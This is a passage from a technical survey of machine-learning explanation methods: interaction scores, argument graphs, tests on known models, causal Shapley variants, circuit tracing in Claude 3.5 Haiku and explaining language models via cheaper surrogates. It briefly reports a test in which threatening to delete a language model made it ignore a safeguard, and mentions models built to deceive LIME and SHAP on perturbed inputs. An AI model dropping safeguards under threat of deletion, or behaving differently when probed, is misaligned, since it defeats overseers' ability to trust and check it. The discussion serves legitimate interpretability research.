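3. Repeat the queries with shifted masks. A shift keeps or flips the coefficient's sign depending on which features are in its set, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. SPEX designs the shifts with an error-correcting code, of the kind that lets a receiver repair a garbled message, so some noise does no harm.
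4. Subtract the terms found so far and search the remaining bins again.

With 100 features, finding interactions of up to five features this way takes about 20,000 queries, even though there are over 75 million sets of exactly five.

The number of interactions in a model depends on how we write it. In this Fourier form, the exclusive-or needs only a constant and one pair term. Model A needs all eight possible terms, though it needs only three as a polynomial. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier form because noise in the model's outputs had spoiled an earlier search for polynomial terms.

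The SPEX paper measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 random maskings of each input, using the same R-squared as for LIME with equal weights. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score single features. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the interactions SPEX found between sentences agreed with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. The advantage was smaller on short inputs. Methods that score every pair did about as well as SPEX at finding the words whose removal most changes the model's verdict on a film review.

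ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues' successor to SPEX, needs about a tenth as many queries for the same accuracy. It masks random subsets of the input, trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works if strong interactions among many features usually come with strong interactions among fewer of them, such as the pairs within a three-way interaction. Trees find such patterns easily because they add one feature at a time.

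To test the assumption, Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each of the strongest interactions, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the smaller set was also among the strongest. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases. The exclusive-or is a counterexample, since it has a pair term and no single-feature terms. Splitting on either input alone brings no immediate improvement, so a tree that selects its first split by that measure won't favor either input. The 80% result suggests that such cases are uncommon in these two tasks, but a model that compares two fields in a table, as our lender's program does, could easily contain one.

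The tests used between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* masks for *n* features, or roughly 5,000 to 20,000 for a 300-word review. LIME uses 5,000 by default for text. On average, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs 15% to 25% better than a linear surrogate did. As the number of masks grew, the linear surrogate stopped improving but ProxySPEX kept improving, which is what we would expect if the linear surrogate was missing interactions.

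Butler and colleagues leave SHAP out of the comparison because earlier tests gave it an R-squared below 0, which is worse than always guessing the average. That result is a little unfair to SHAP, because KernelSHAP forces its surrogate to match the model's output exactly on the full and empty inputs, while a random mask usually hides about half of the words.

These methods still produce long explanations. ProxySPEX needed around 200 terms to keep its accuracy on the sentiment and captioning tasks, which is too many for a person to read for each film review. But Butler and colleagues used a program to search the terms for the set of features whose removal should change the output most. Removing that set changed the output over 20% more than removing the features with the largest linear coefficients.

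### Scores for groups

Hierarchical methods need fewer scores because they consider only nested groups, such as words, phrases and whole sentences. If each step joins two neighbouring groups, a six-word sentence has 11 groups, compared with 15 possible pairs and 20 possible triples. These methods assume that words that act together are adjacent. This holds for "never fails" but not for a negation at the start of a long sentence, and the columns of a loan table have no natural neighbours.

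Other hierarchical methods start with paragraphs and then examine only the important ones sentence by sentence or word by word. Kang and colleagues point out that these methods do not explicitly compute interactions.

*ProToMEx* (Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn, 2026) groups feature values that tend to occur together. In its example, a lender might refuse an application because of low income and high debt, or because of an unstable employment history. A single ranking of features mixes these reasons. The program queries the model on many artificial inputs and turns each one into a "document", whose words are the feature values and the model's answer. It then runs a topic model, a statistical method for finding words that appear together in texts, and treats each topic as one possible reason.

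For Model A, we hope for one topic with income and collateral and another with income and guarantor. These would show the alternatives that an Anchors rule leaves out. But training doesn't require a topic to be sufficient for the decision, so a topic could just contain values that are common among approved applicants. Georgara and colleagues report that accuracy was comparable to that of SHAP and LIME, and that explanations took 30 to 40 times less computing time when the training time was spread over many explanations.

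### The "hot sausages" review

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni build groups from the patterns their classifier already uses. The flat list for "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant" puts "better" first, even though the pattern for "nothing" followed by a positive word cancels most of the weight of "better".

AXPLR treats the patterns as arguments for or against a positive verdict and connects related patterns in a graph. One pattern is more specific than another if every text that matches the first also matches the second. For example, "nothing" followed by a positive word is more specific than both "nothing" and "positive word". Connected arguments support each other if they favour the same class and attack each other if they favour opposite classes. "Hot sausages" is unrelated to the other patterns, so its weight stays at 0.5.

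In the bottom-up version, general patterns act on specific ones. The combined pattern starts with a strength of 0.9 for the negative class. The support from "nothing" adds 0.4, and the attack from "better" subtracts 1.2, which leaves 0.1. In the top-down version, the combined pattern acts on the two general ones and splits its 0.9 equally between them. "Nothing" rises from 0.4 to 0.85 for the negative class, and "better" falls from 1.2 to 0.75 for the positive class.

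| Pattern | Flat list | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "better" | 1.2 | 0.75 | |
| "hot sausages" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "nothing" | −0.4 | −0.85 | |
| "nothing" + positive word | −0.9 | | −0.1 |
| constant | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Only the bottom-up version puts "hot sausages" first, while the top-down version still gives "better" as the main reason for the positive verdict. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider both directions legitimate, so the order of the reasons depends partly on how the designer chooses to present them.

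The top-down numbers are also Shapley values. If we treat "nothing", "better" and "hot sausages" as three features and delete the absent ones, the −0.9 is the joint effect of "nothing" and "better", and each gets half of it. The bottom-up version scores "nothing better" as one phrase, as a hierarchical method would. Deleting that phrase would raise the total by 0.1, which matches its score. Both versions therefore contain the same interaction, but only the bottom-up one shows that "better" does not help this review.

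### What people gained from the extra structure

In one experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared the scores with people's judgements. They took 500 clothing reviews and 500 text messages that the classifiers had labelled with over 90% confidence. Crowd workers rated patterns and phrases from these texts on a five-point scale. The scale ran from clearly negative to clearly positive for reviews, and from clearly not spam to clearly spam for messages. Five people answered each question.

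For clothing reviews, the flat scores had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.53 with the workers' ratings, depending on how the researchers presented the patterns. The strengths at the top level of the graph had higher correlations, 0.63 to 0.69 for the top-down version and 0.60 to 0.63 for the bottom-up one. In the spam task, the workers barely agreed with each other, so we can conclude little from the results. The higher correlations for reviews do show an improvement, but in how plausible the scores seem to people, since the workers judged phrases outside their reviews and knew nothing about the classifier. The flat scores already described the classifier's weights exactly.

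The other experiment tested whether explanations could teach people to recognize fake hotel reviews. The researchers divided 100 participants equally among four kinds of explanation: single words from a simple linear classifier, the flat list of patterns, the top level of the bottom-up graph, and the same graph with expandable details. Each participant judged ten reviews, studied ten others with answers and explanations, then judged the first ten twice more, once without explanations and once with them.

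| Average score out of 10 | Before | After the tutorial | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 5.68 | 5.12 | 6.56 |
| Flat list of patterns | 5.64 | 5.68 | 6.56 |
| Graph, top level | 5.40 | 5.60 | 6.56 |
| Graph with details | 5.24 | 5.44 | 6.76 |

The tutorial alone did not help. Participants did significantly better when they could see explanations, but the kind of explanation made no significant difference. No one with the expandable graph mentioned finding its details useful. With 25 people per group and ten reviews each, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

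It is also unclear how much the participants used the explanations as reasons. In the final round, the researchers hid the classifier's verdict but coloured the evidence for each side. One successful participant, asked how to spot a fake, answered, "If it has more red than green." Counting colours is a good way to guess the classifier's verdict, and the classifiers scored 8.2 and 9.4 out of 10 on these reviews, so a participant could do well this way with little need for interactions.

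### Tests on models with known parts

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested explanations on models whose correct explanation was known. Each model is a sum of parts that each use one or more features, as in x₁ + e^(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁. They generated 2,000 such formulas and trained models with this structure on four real datasets.

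A part of the model that uses two features has one true contribution, but LIME and SHAP give each feature its own score. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add the two scores before comparing the sum with the true value. If several parts share features, as in the example, they combine those parts into one group.

In the synthetic tests, errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP did best of the five methods. On real data, it did far better than LIME. The table gives cosine distances, where 0 means the scores have the right proportions and 1 means they are unrelated to the true ones. The additive models use smooth curves.

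| Dataset | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | additive | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| | neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | additive | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| | neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO credit | additive | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| | neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no", but the results support a more favourable answer for SHAP. SHAP divides a joint effect only among the features that take part in it, so exact marginal scores would add up correctly for every group. Any remaining error must come from estimating the scores, which becomes harder as models become more complicated.

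Some of LIME's errors also come from how the test computes contributions, rather than from interactions. The test multiplies each LIME coefficient by the feature's value. For a model that outputs x², the slope at x = 3 is 6, so even a perfect local line would give x a contribution of 6 × 3 = 18, while the true contribution is 9. The line's intercept of −9 makes up the difference, but the test does not count it towards x.

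The test adds scores within a group, so it cannot detect the problem at the start of this section. SHAP's two scores of −0.25 for the exclusive-or add up to −0.5, which is the joint effect relative to the base value. SHAP would therefore get a perfect score on the test, even though its explanation doesn't show how the two answers work together.

### When a single score is enough

The best defence of single scores is that they are meant as summaries. A model with 20 yes/no features has over a million possible inputs, so any explanation short enough to read must omit most of its behaviour. SHAP splits each joint effect equally among the features that contribute to it, and the scores plus the baseline add up to the model's output. Someone who wants to know how features interact can compute the interactions separately.

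This defence works well when the model is close to additive around the input, as in the scorecard, where single scores leave nothing out. It also works when the question is which features the model uses at all. For the exclusive-or, SHAP gives each answer a score of 0.25 or −0.25 for every applicant, so an engineer who averages the sizes of the scores will correctly keep both columns. An engineer who relied on LIME's zeros might remove both, so the defence does not cover LIME here.

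A single score is not enough when someone wants to act on one feature. An applicant can't tell from the guarantor's score of 1/6 in Model A that losing the guarantor wouldn't affect the decision while she has collateral, but would get her rejected if she had lost the collateral too.

Merging related features can help, but it changes the scores. If we treat collateral and guarantor as one feature called "security", income and security each get 1/2. When collateral and guarantor are scored separately, their scores add up to only 1/3. Merging them also lowers income's score from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

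A more useful compromise is to keep the single scores and describe the one or two strongest interactions in words. For Model A, the most helpful addition would be that collateral and a guarantor can replace each other, and Model B would get the same sentence.

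## Explaining decisions that pass through intermediate steps

Model A computes whether a loan is "secured" before it decides, and Model B does not. LIME, SHAP, Anchors and the interaction methods still give the same explanations for both, because the two models produce the same outputs. The same limit provably applies to any method that relies only on a model's inputs and outputs.

### What queries cannot distinguish

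Two models can give the same output for every possible input. We can run the same explanation program on both, with the same input, settings, background data and random seed.

1. The program chooses its first query from these starting conditions alone. It therefore sends both models the same query and gets the same output back.
2. It chooses each later query from the starting conditions and the outputs so far. As long as those outputs match, the next query matches too, and so does its output.
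3. It computes the explanation from the finished record of queries and outputs. The two records are identical, so the explanations are as well.

Explanations generated with different seeds can differ, but only as much as those from two runs on a single model. The proof holds for any number of queries, whether the program returns weights, a rule, a tree or a list of interactions.

Even a complete list of interactions can't show whether a model uses an intermediate step. Model A's polynomial, IC + IG − ICG, factors into I(C + G − CG), and the bracket is exactly "secured". But Model B's two routes give 1 − (1 − IC)(1 − IG), which multiplies out to the same polynomial. The factored form shows that a "secured" step is one way to make these decisions, but it is no evidence that the model has one.

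With its cut-off of 5/6, the scorecard is a third model of this kind, and the total is the only intermediate quantity it computes. Changing a value inside the three models shows how they differ.

| | Model A | Model B | Scorecard with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed on the way | "secured" | two routes | a total |
| Change | set "secured" to "no" | disable the collateral route | lower the total by 1/6 |
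| Applicant with income, collateral and guarantor | refused | approved | approved |
| Approvals left, out of three | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If we force "secured" to "no", Model A rejects our applicant, even though her collateral and guarantor are still on the form. Model B still approves her loan through the guarantor route. Nobody could predict these results from the table of outputs, no matter how many explanations they had read.

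The proof applies only if the models agree on every query, including perturbations that describe impossible applicants. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared attributions for models with equivalent predictions and found large differences, especially between different kinds of model, such as trees and linear models. These differences do not contradict the proof, because models that agree on a test set can still differ on perturbations or in the probabilities behind their labels.

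A and B are an artificial pair, since two large networks from separate training runs will almost never give the same output for every input. The argument is still useful for a single network, because an explanation based on queries fits every mechanism that would have given the same answers and can't show which one the network uses.

### Should identical functions get identical explanations?

Many researchers would say that two models that compute the same function should get the same explanation. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call this requirement implementation invariance and make it one of two fundamental axioms for attribution methods. They argue that attribution means dividing credit for the output among the inputs, a definition that does not depend on how the model works inside. A network may also have more parameters than it needs.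 Two training runs could then reach different parameters that compute the same function, and it would be undesirable if the attributions depended on which run the developers kept.

Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. Computing the gradients uses the network's internals, but their values depend only on the function the network computes, so the method meets the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. LIME meets it too, which the paper that introduced integrated gradients counts in LIME's favour. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) applies the same requirement to interaction scores. It criticizes an earlier method that reads interactions from a network's first layer, because two networks can represent the same function with very different first layers.

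Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the best-known method whose explanations can change with the order of a network's intermediate steps, even when the output stays the same. It starts with the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it, until all the credit reaches the inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with a product of three numbers. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24 whichever pair the network multiplies first. LRP halves the credit at each multiplication, so the number multiplied last gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

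| | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP on (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP on x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Removing one input, either network | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| SHAP with a baseline of 0, either network | 8 | 8 | 8 |

You et al. also trained small attention networks on handwritten digits, in two versions that differed only in this grouping, and found that the two versions' LRP scores were not fully correlated. Standard language models have another operation between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping, so the result applies less directly to them.

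The criticism of the LRP numbers is fair when they are used as scores for inputs. The 12 contains information about the order of the calculation, but a reader would take it to mean that x₃ matters twice as much as x₂.

Even a method that depends on how a model is implemented may not reveal the model's intermediate steps. Suppose we pass an approval back through the loan models and split the credit equally among the active inputs of each step. In Model A, income and "secured" get 1/2 each, and "secured" passes 1/4 to collateral and 1/4 to the guarantor. In Model B, each route gets 1/2 and splits it equally between income and one kind of security. Income again gets 1/2 in total, and collateral and the guarantor get 1/4 each. The input scores are the same for both models, and only the scores of the intermediate steps differ.

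Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, spell out an assumption that makes the requirement much stronger: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Models A and B are a counterexample to the assumption, unless "reasoning process" means only the function from inputs to outputs. In that case, the assumption is true by definition and has no bearing on intermediate steps. Sundararajan and colleagues claim less for their axiom, and say in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions or "the logic employed by the network".

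Input scores can still help someone find a fault inside a model. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms got identical scores even though they had bonds to different neighbours. The scores suggested a fault but didn't show its cause. The researchers had to examine the architecture to find that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

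Which view is right depends on the question. A regulator who asks whether changing an applicant's sex changes the decision is concerned with outputs, and should not get a different answer because the lender has rewritten its software. Someone repairing a model needs to know which part to change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a tester who finds that threatening to delete a language model makes it ignore a safeguard. The test proves that the safeguard can fail, but does not show which components were responsible or how to fix them.

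Monitoring also requires access to a model's intermediate steps. A bank could log how often Model A treats a loan as secured and raise an alarm if the share jumps. It couldn't get the same figure from Model B's intermediate steps, because both of Model B's routes are off for applicants without an income, whatever security they have.

Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) also conclude in *XAI Handbook* that an explanation should not rely on a model's inputs and predictions alone, but for a different reason. They cite models built to deceive LIME and SHAP, which behave one way on real inputs and another way on perturbed ones. The deception is therefore in those models' outputs, whereas models A and B give the same outputs as each other on both kinds of input.

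### A graph of supporting and attacking units

In a 2020 paper, Albini and colleagues criticized "flat" explanations and tried to replace them. Their main example is a small neural network that sorts news articles into four topics. They build the explanation in three steps.

1. Choose the units to include. For this network, they are the 150 word positions of the input, 20 filters and the predicted topic. A filter is a hidden unit that responds to certain short phrases.
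2. Connect them in a graph. A filter supports the predicted topic if LRP gives it positive credit, and attacks the topic if the credit is negative. Words support or attack filters in the same way, and the size of the credit gives the strength of each connection.
3. Cut the graph down and make it readable. The graph for one article had 73 nodes, so the reader sees only the three strongest supporters and attackers. A word cloud stands for each filter and shows the training phrases that activate it most. Clicking on a cloud highlights the words of the article that supported or attacked that filter.

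Albini and colleagues therefore rely on the method that attribution theorists criticize for depending on the implementation. The dependence does no harm here, because they want to describe the implementation. They also built versions for image recognition and for the COMPAS data on reoffending. The third step has to discard a lot in the image version, where one graph had almost 1.5 million nodes and the reader saw 8 of the 512 filters.

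Albini and colleagues first tested another assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, that if a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, it has reasoned about them similarly. To make pairs of similar inputs, they ran texts through machine translation, added noise to pictures, or changed one entry in a row of a table. They kept the pairs for which the predicted probability changed by less than 5%, then compared the activations, the values of the hidden units. The activations differed by 19.2% to 41.3% on average, depending on the network.

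The percentage is the total change in the activations divided by the average of their two totals. It ranges from 0% for identical activations to 200% for activations with no overlap. For example, both loan models approve an applicant with income and collateral and an applicant with income and a guarantor. In Model A, "secured" is 1 for both applicants, so the difference is 0%. In Model B, they qualify through different routes, so the difference is 200%.

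The result is harder to interpret for the neural networks. A translated article contains different words, so a network's filters will respond differently even if the network follows the same procedure. The experiment shows that the hidden values can change a good deal while the output barely changes, which a flat explanation would not report, but it doesn't show that the network reached its answer in a different way.

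Albini and colleagues then restricted the comparison to pairs whose activations also differed by less than 20%. The strengths of the hidden units in their explanations differed 32.2% to 55.8% less for these pairs. We would expect a reduction, because Albini and colleagues compute the strengths from quantities inside the network.

The second experiment had 72 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The network was over 95% confident about every article used. Some tasks tested whether participants could make sense of the hidden units.

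| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the topic that fits a word cloud | over 97% chose a topic that the filter strongly supports |
| Choose which of four phrases fits a word cloud | 65.5% correct, against 25% by guessing |
| Name the article's topic from the strongest supporter and attacker alone | over 80% correct |

Each participant also saw a bar chart of the topic probabilities, the graph, and an explanation from either LIME or SHAP, and answered "no", "somewhat" or "yes" to questions about each. Participants thought the graph gave more insight into how the network works than LIME (p < 0.004) or SHAP (p < 0.006). They also trusted it more than SHAP (p < 0.002), but not significantly more than LIME (p = 0.32). Albini and colleagues attribute this to the participants' lack of expertise, which is a guess, since they did not run the study with experts.

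The insight ratings show that people felt they had learned something about the network. The higher rating for the graph is unsurprising because it displays hidden units and LIME does not, and the rating would probably have been just as high if the graph had been wrong. To test understanding, the researchers could have asked participants to predict the effect of switching off a particular filter, then compared their answers with those of people who had seen LIME. The tasks in the table come closer to testing this, but they used only the graph, so they don't show that it works better than a flat explanation.

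### Scoring and changing intermediate values

With access to a model's internals, Shapley values can divide the credit among intermediate values as well as inputs. In Model A, income and "secured" get 1/2 each, and in Model B the two routes get 1/2 each, so the models now have different explanations. Merging collateral and guarantor into one feature also gives security 1/2, but that calculation only switches inputs on and off, so it gives the same answer for Model B. The score for "secured" comes from changing the stored value itself. For neural networks, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends integrated gradients to internal neurons.

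Somebody named a value in Model A "secured", but the units of a trained network have no names. Before calling a hidden value "secured", we should check that it is high for secured loans and low for others. This pattern alone is weak evidence, because the network might compute the value and never use it. The stronger test is an intervention, which replaces the value in the middle of a run.

1. Run the model on another applicant, who has an income but no security, and record the value. In Model A it is 0.
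2. Run the model on our applicant, but replace her value with the recorded one.
3. Compare the output with what the name predicts. If the value really stands for "secured", the model should now refuse her.

Model A passes the test. In Model B, if we copy the collateral route's value from the same applicant, our applicant still gets the loan, so that value can't represent "secured".

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) turns this idea into a definition. A system implements a computation if the computation's causal structure is a simplified version of the system's own, once we translate the system's states into suitable variables. Whether a system meets this definition depends a lot on which translations we allow. In Model B, we could define "secured" as "at least one route is on". This is always correct for applicants with an income. But if an applicant has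 collateral and no income, both routes are off, so her loan counts as unsecured under this translation, but as secured in Model A. A researcher who tested only applicants with an income would wrongly conclude that B has the same intermediate step as A.

Access to a model's internals does not always identify a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute exclusive-or. Incompatible explanations of its internals met the same standards of validity. Some described different algorithms, and others placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Interventions rule out many wrong explanations, but more than one may remain. A more modest aim is to determine whether two models work in the same way without describing how either works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across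 Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an algorithm for this and demonstrates it on toy models and language models.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from the AI company Anthropic. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a similar sentence. A flat explanation would presumably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital" in both cases.

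They used a method called circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so the method first translates the neurons into units that are easier to interpret. (Both papers call these units "features", although they are not inputs.)

1. Train a replacement for the parts of the network that process each word. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million units, and only a small fraction are active at any one time.
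2. For the sentence under study, add correction terms so that the replacement reproduces the original model's output exactly. Keep the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, as they were in the original run.
3. Calculate how strongly each active unit pushes the others and the output, and draw the result as a graph.
4. Remove the parts of the graph that have little influence. With the default settings, this leaves about a tenth of the units and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
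5. Look at texts that activate each remaining unit, give the units labels, and group similar ones by hand.
6. Test the graph by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

In the graph for this sentence, the "Dallas" units activate units for "Texas", and the word "capital" activates units that prepare the model to name a capital. Together, they promote "Austin". The graph also has a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step calculation and a shortcut.

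Suppressing groups of units in the original model had the effects the graph predicted. Suppressing the "Dallas" group reduced activity in the "Texas" group but hardly changed the group for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made the model continue the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the units for "California". Then, in the original sentence, they suppressed the "Texas" units and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the sentence still said "Dallas".

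A method that only queries the model can also get "Sacramento" by changing "Dallas" to "Oakland". But a model that had only memorized which capital goes with each city would give the same answer, so the result wouldn't show an intermediate step. Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model changes the state but not the city, just as forcing "secured" to "no" leaves the collateral and the guarantor on the form. A model that relied only on memorized pairs would have no internal "Texas" to replace.

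One reason for caution is that the graph describes the replacement model, not the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model on sentences that the original completed correctly but without great confidence. The two models agreed on the next word or word fragment only half the time. The correction terms close this gap for a single sentence, but, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms. This is why the researchers need the interventions. Queries have the same problem with Models A and B.

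The interventions are also somewhat artificial. To suppress a group of units, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, a state the model might never reach on its own. Perturbed inputs can be unrealistic in the same way, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. Some of the agreement between graph and model is built in, because the technique holds the layers before the intervention at values that follow from the graph. A match in those layers therefore proves nothing. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effects on the model's actual output as the most important evidence, and the answer "Sacramento" is one such effect.

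The method also doesn't explain why the model moved information from one word to another, because it takes the attention patterns as given. The correction terms have no interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and that their published examples are successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas sentence shows that a model can use an internal step of this kind, but not how often models do so.

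The work is also slow. A graph can still have hundreds of units and tens of thousands of connections after the removal step. According to *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an experienced person needs about two hours per input. The post describes an attempt to automate the labelling and grouping, starting with the Dallas graph.

### Causal graphs of the inputs

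Some versions of SHAP use a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The arrows usually describe the world that the inputs come from rather than the model's intermediate steps, so finding those steps usually still requires looking inside the model.

The lender's payslip column shows how they work. An income causes a payslip, and every applicant has both or neither. One model uses only the income column and another only the payslip column. Each outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so they agree on every real applicant. For an applicant with both, there is again 1/2 to divide between the columns.

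Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. They are usually computed using the conditional method to fill in absent features. Income always comes first here, and knowing it determines the payslip value, so income gets the whole 1/2 in both models.

Causal Shapley values use all the orders but change how absent features behave. When the program adds a feature, it treats the value as if someone had set it by hand, then updates only the absent features that depend on it in the causal graph. Setting income therefore also affects the payslip, but setting the payslip doesn't affect income. In the model that uses only payslips, either feature raises the average output to 1 if it comes first, so each scores 1/4. In the model that uses only income, adding the payslip first changes nothing, so income gets all the credit.

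| | Reads only income: income, payslip | Reads only payslips: income, payslip |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Asymmetric | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Causal | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows instead of the features. It adds arrows from income and payslip to the model's output. For the model that uses only the payslip, the arrows from income to payslip and from payslip to output each get 1/2, and the arrow from income to output gets 0. This shows the reader that income matters, but only through the payslip. For the other model, the arrow from income to output gets 1/2 and the other two arrows get 0.

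This is a better answer than a single score for someone who wants to know what would happen if an applicant's circumstances changed. But the scores will be wrong if the arrow in the graph should point the other way, or if a variable missing from the table causes both features. No one could detect either error from the model's outputs.

None of these methods can distinguish Model A from Model B. Whatever arrows we draw between income, collateral and guarantor, the program still uses only the model's outputs, so the proof at the start of this section applies. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which spreads credit along causal paths using gradients, also proves that its method gives the same attributions to two models with the same input-output behaviour if the graph stays fixed.

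We could add "secured" to the graph ourselves, between the two kinds of security and the decision. Shapley Flow would then send credit through "secured" for Model B as well as Model A, because we put the step there. Someone has to look inside Model A first to make the graph describe its calculation.

The opposite mistake is to treat an intermediate step in the model as a fact about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that an explanation can accurately identify a feature the model relies on without showing whether that feature belongs to the phenomenon being modeled. For example, a model that reads medical scans may rely on the patient's position in the scanner. A perfect explanation of the model would reveal this, but it would not show that the position is related to the disease. Similarly, a 1 for "secured"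 shows that Model A counted the loan as secured, but the lender would have to value the collateral to find out whether it would get its money back.

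## Explaining language models and agents that work in steps

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the prompt and the text it has written so far. LIME and SHAP can explain such a model in the usual way, by removing parts of the prompt and querying the model again. But the user first has to decide what counts as a feature and how to turn the model's written answer into a number. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the user also has to decide what to do with that reasoning when the prompt changes.

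### Choosing the units and the number to explain

The features can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. If a search tool adds ten documents to the prompt, a program can calculate exact SHAP scores for the documents, but not for the thousands of tokens the prompt may contain. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes ContextCite, which works much like LIME and uses parts of the context as features.

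The number to explain is easy to choose if the output is already a number. In *Shapley in Context* (2026), a language model outputs a measure of risk for financial texts, and Shapley values divide that risk among parts of the text. For a yes/no question, the program can use the probability of "yes". For free text, it can use the probability the model gives its original response, if the provider reveals it.

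Otherwise, the program has to measure how similar each new response is to the original one. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes a method that compares the words in the two responses and gives more weight to rare words. If a prompt asks for code to sort a list, and removing "sort" produces a completely different response, "sort" gets a high score.

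Comparing words can be misleading when the response contains a decision. If the original response is "Approve the loan" and all words count equally, "Do not approve the loan" has a similarity of 0.77 to it, on a scale from 0 to 1, while "Yes, she qualifies" has a similarity of 0. A removal that reverses the decision would then seem less important than one that only changes the wording. It is safer to extract the decision from each response and explain that.

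Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose a model approves an application 80% of the time, and one sentence of the prompt has no influence on it. If we query the model once with the sentence and once without, the decisions will differ 32% of the time. The sentence can get a nonzero score by chance, although Shapley values are supposed to give zero to a feature that changes nothing. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, show that the implementation determines which Shapley guarantees hold under this randomness. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the noise but multiplies the number of queries.

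*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) goes further and argues that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text. That seems fair if the number being explained is a similarity score. The mathematics of dividing up the score still works, but the user chose the similarity measure, and a different measure would give different Shapley values.

### Using a cheaper model

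In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 queries for each LIME or KernelSHAP explanation. Explaining 50 prompts this way takes 50,000 queries, which they estimate would cost more than $100 with OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o. They propose running the queries on a cheaper model instead.

This can work because two models that give the same answer to every query get the same flat explanation. In practice the two models' answers are only similar, so the method includes two checks.

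1. Before relying on the cheap model, explain a sample of up to 50 inputs with both models. The cheap model passes if a statistical test shows that its explanations are at least 90% as accurate as the expensive model's own.
2. For each new input, compare the two models' answers. If they differ, pay for an explanation of the expensive model.

An explanation is accurate here if its surrogate correctly predicts the expensive model's answers to perturbed inputs. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's answers that LIME surrogates predicted correctly. Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B are smaller models that anyone can download.

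| Task | Surrogate from GPT-4o | From Qwen 2.5 7B | From Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 91.7 | 89.6 | 86.4 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 88.0 | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Short factual answers | 97.7 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Whole film reviews | 78.4 | 70.9 | 73.5 |

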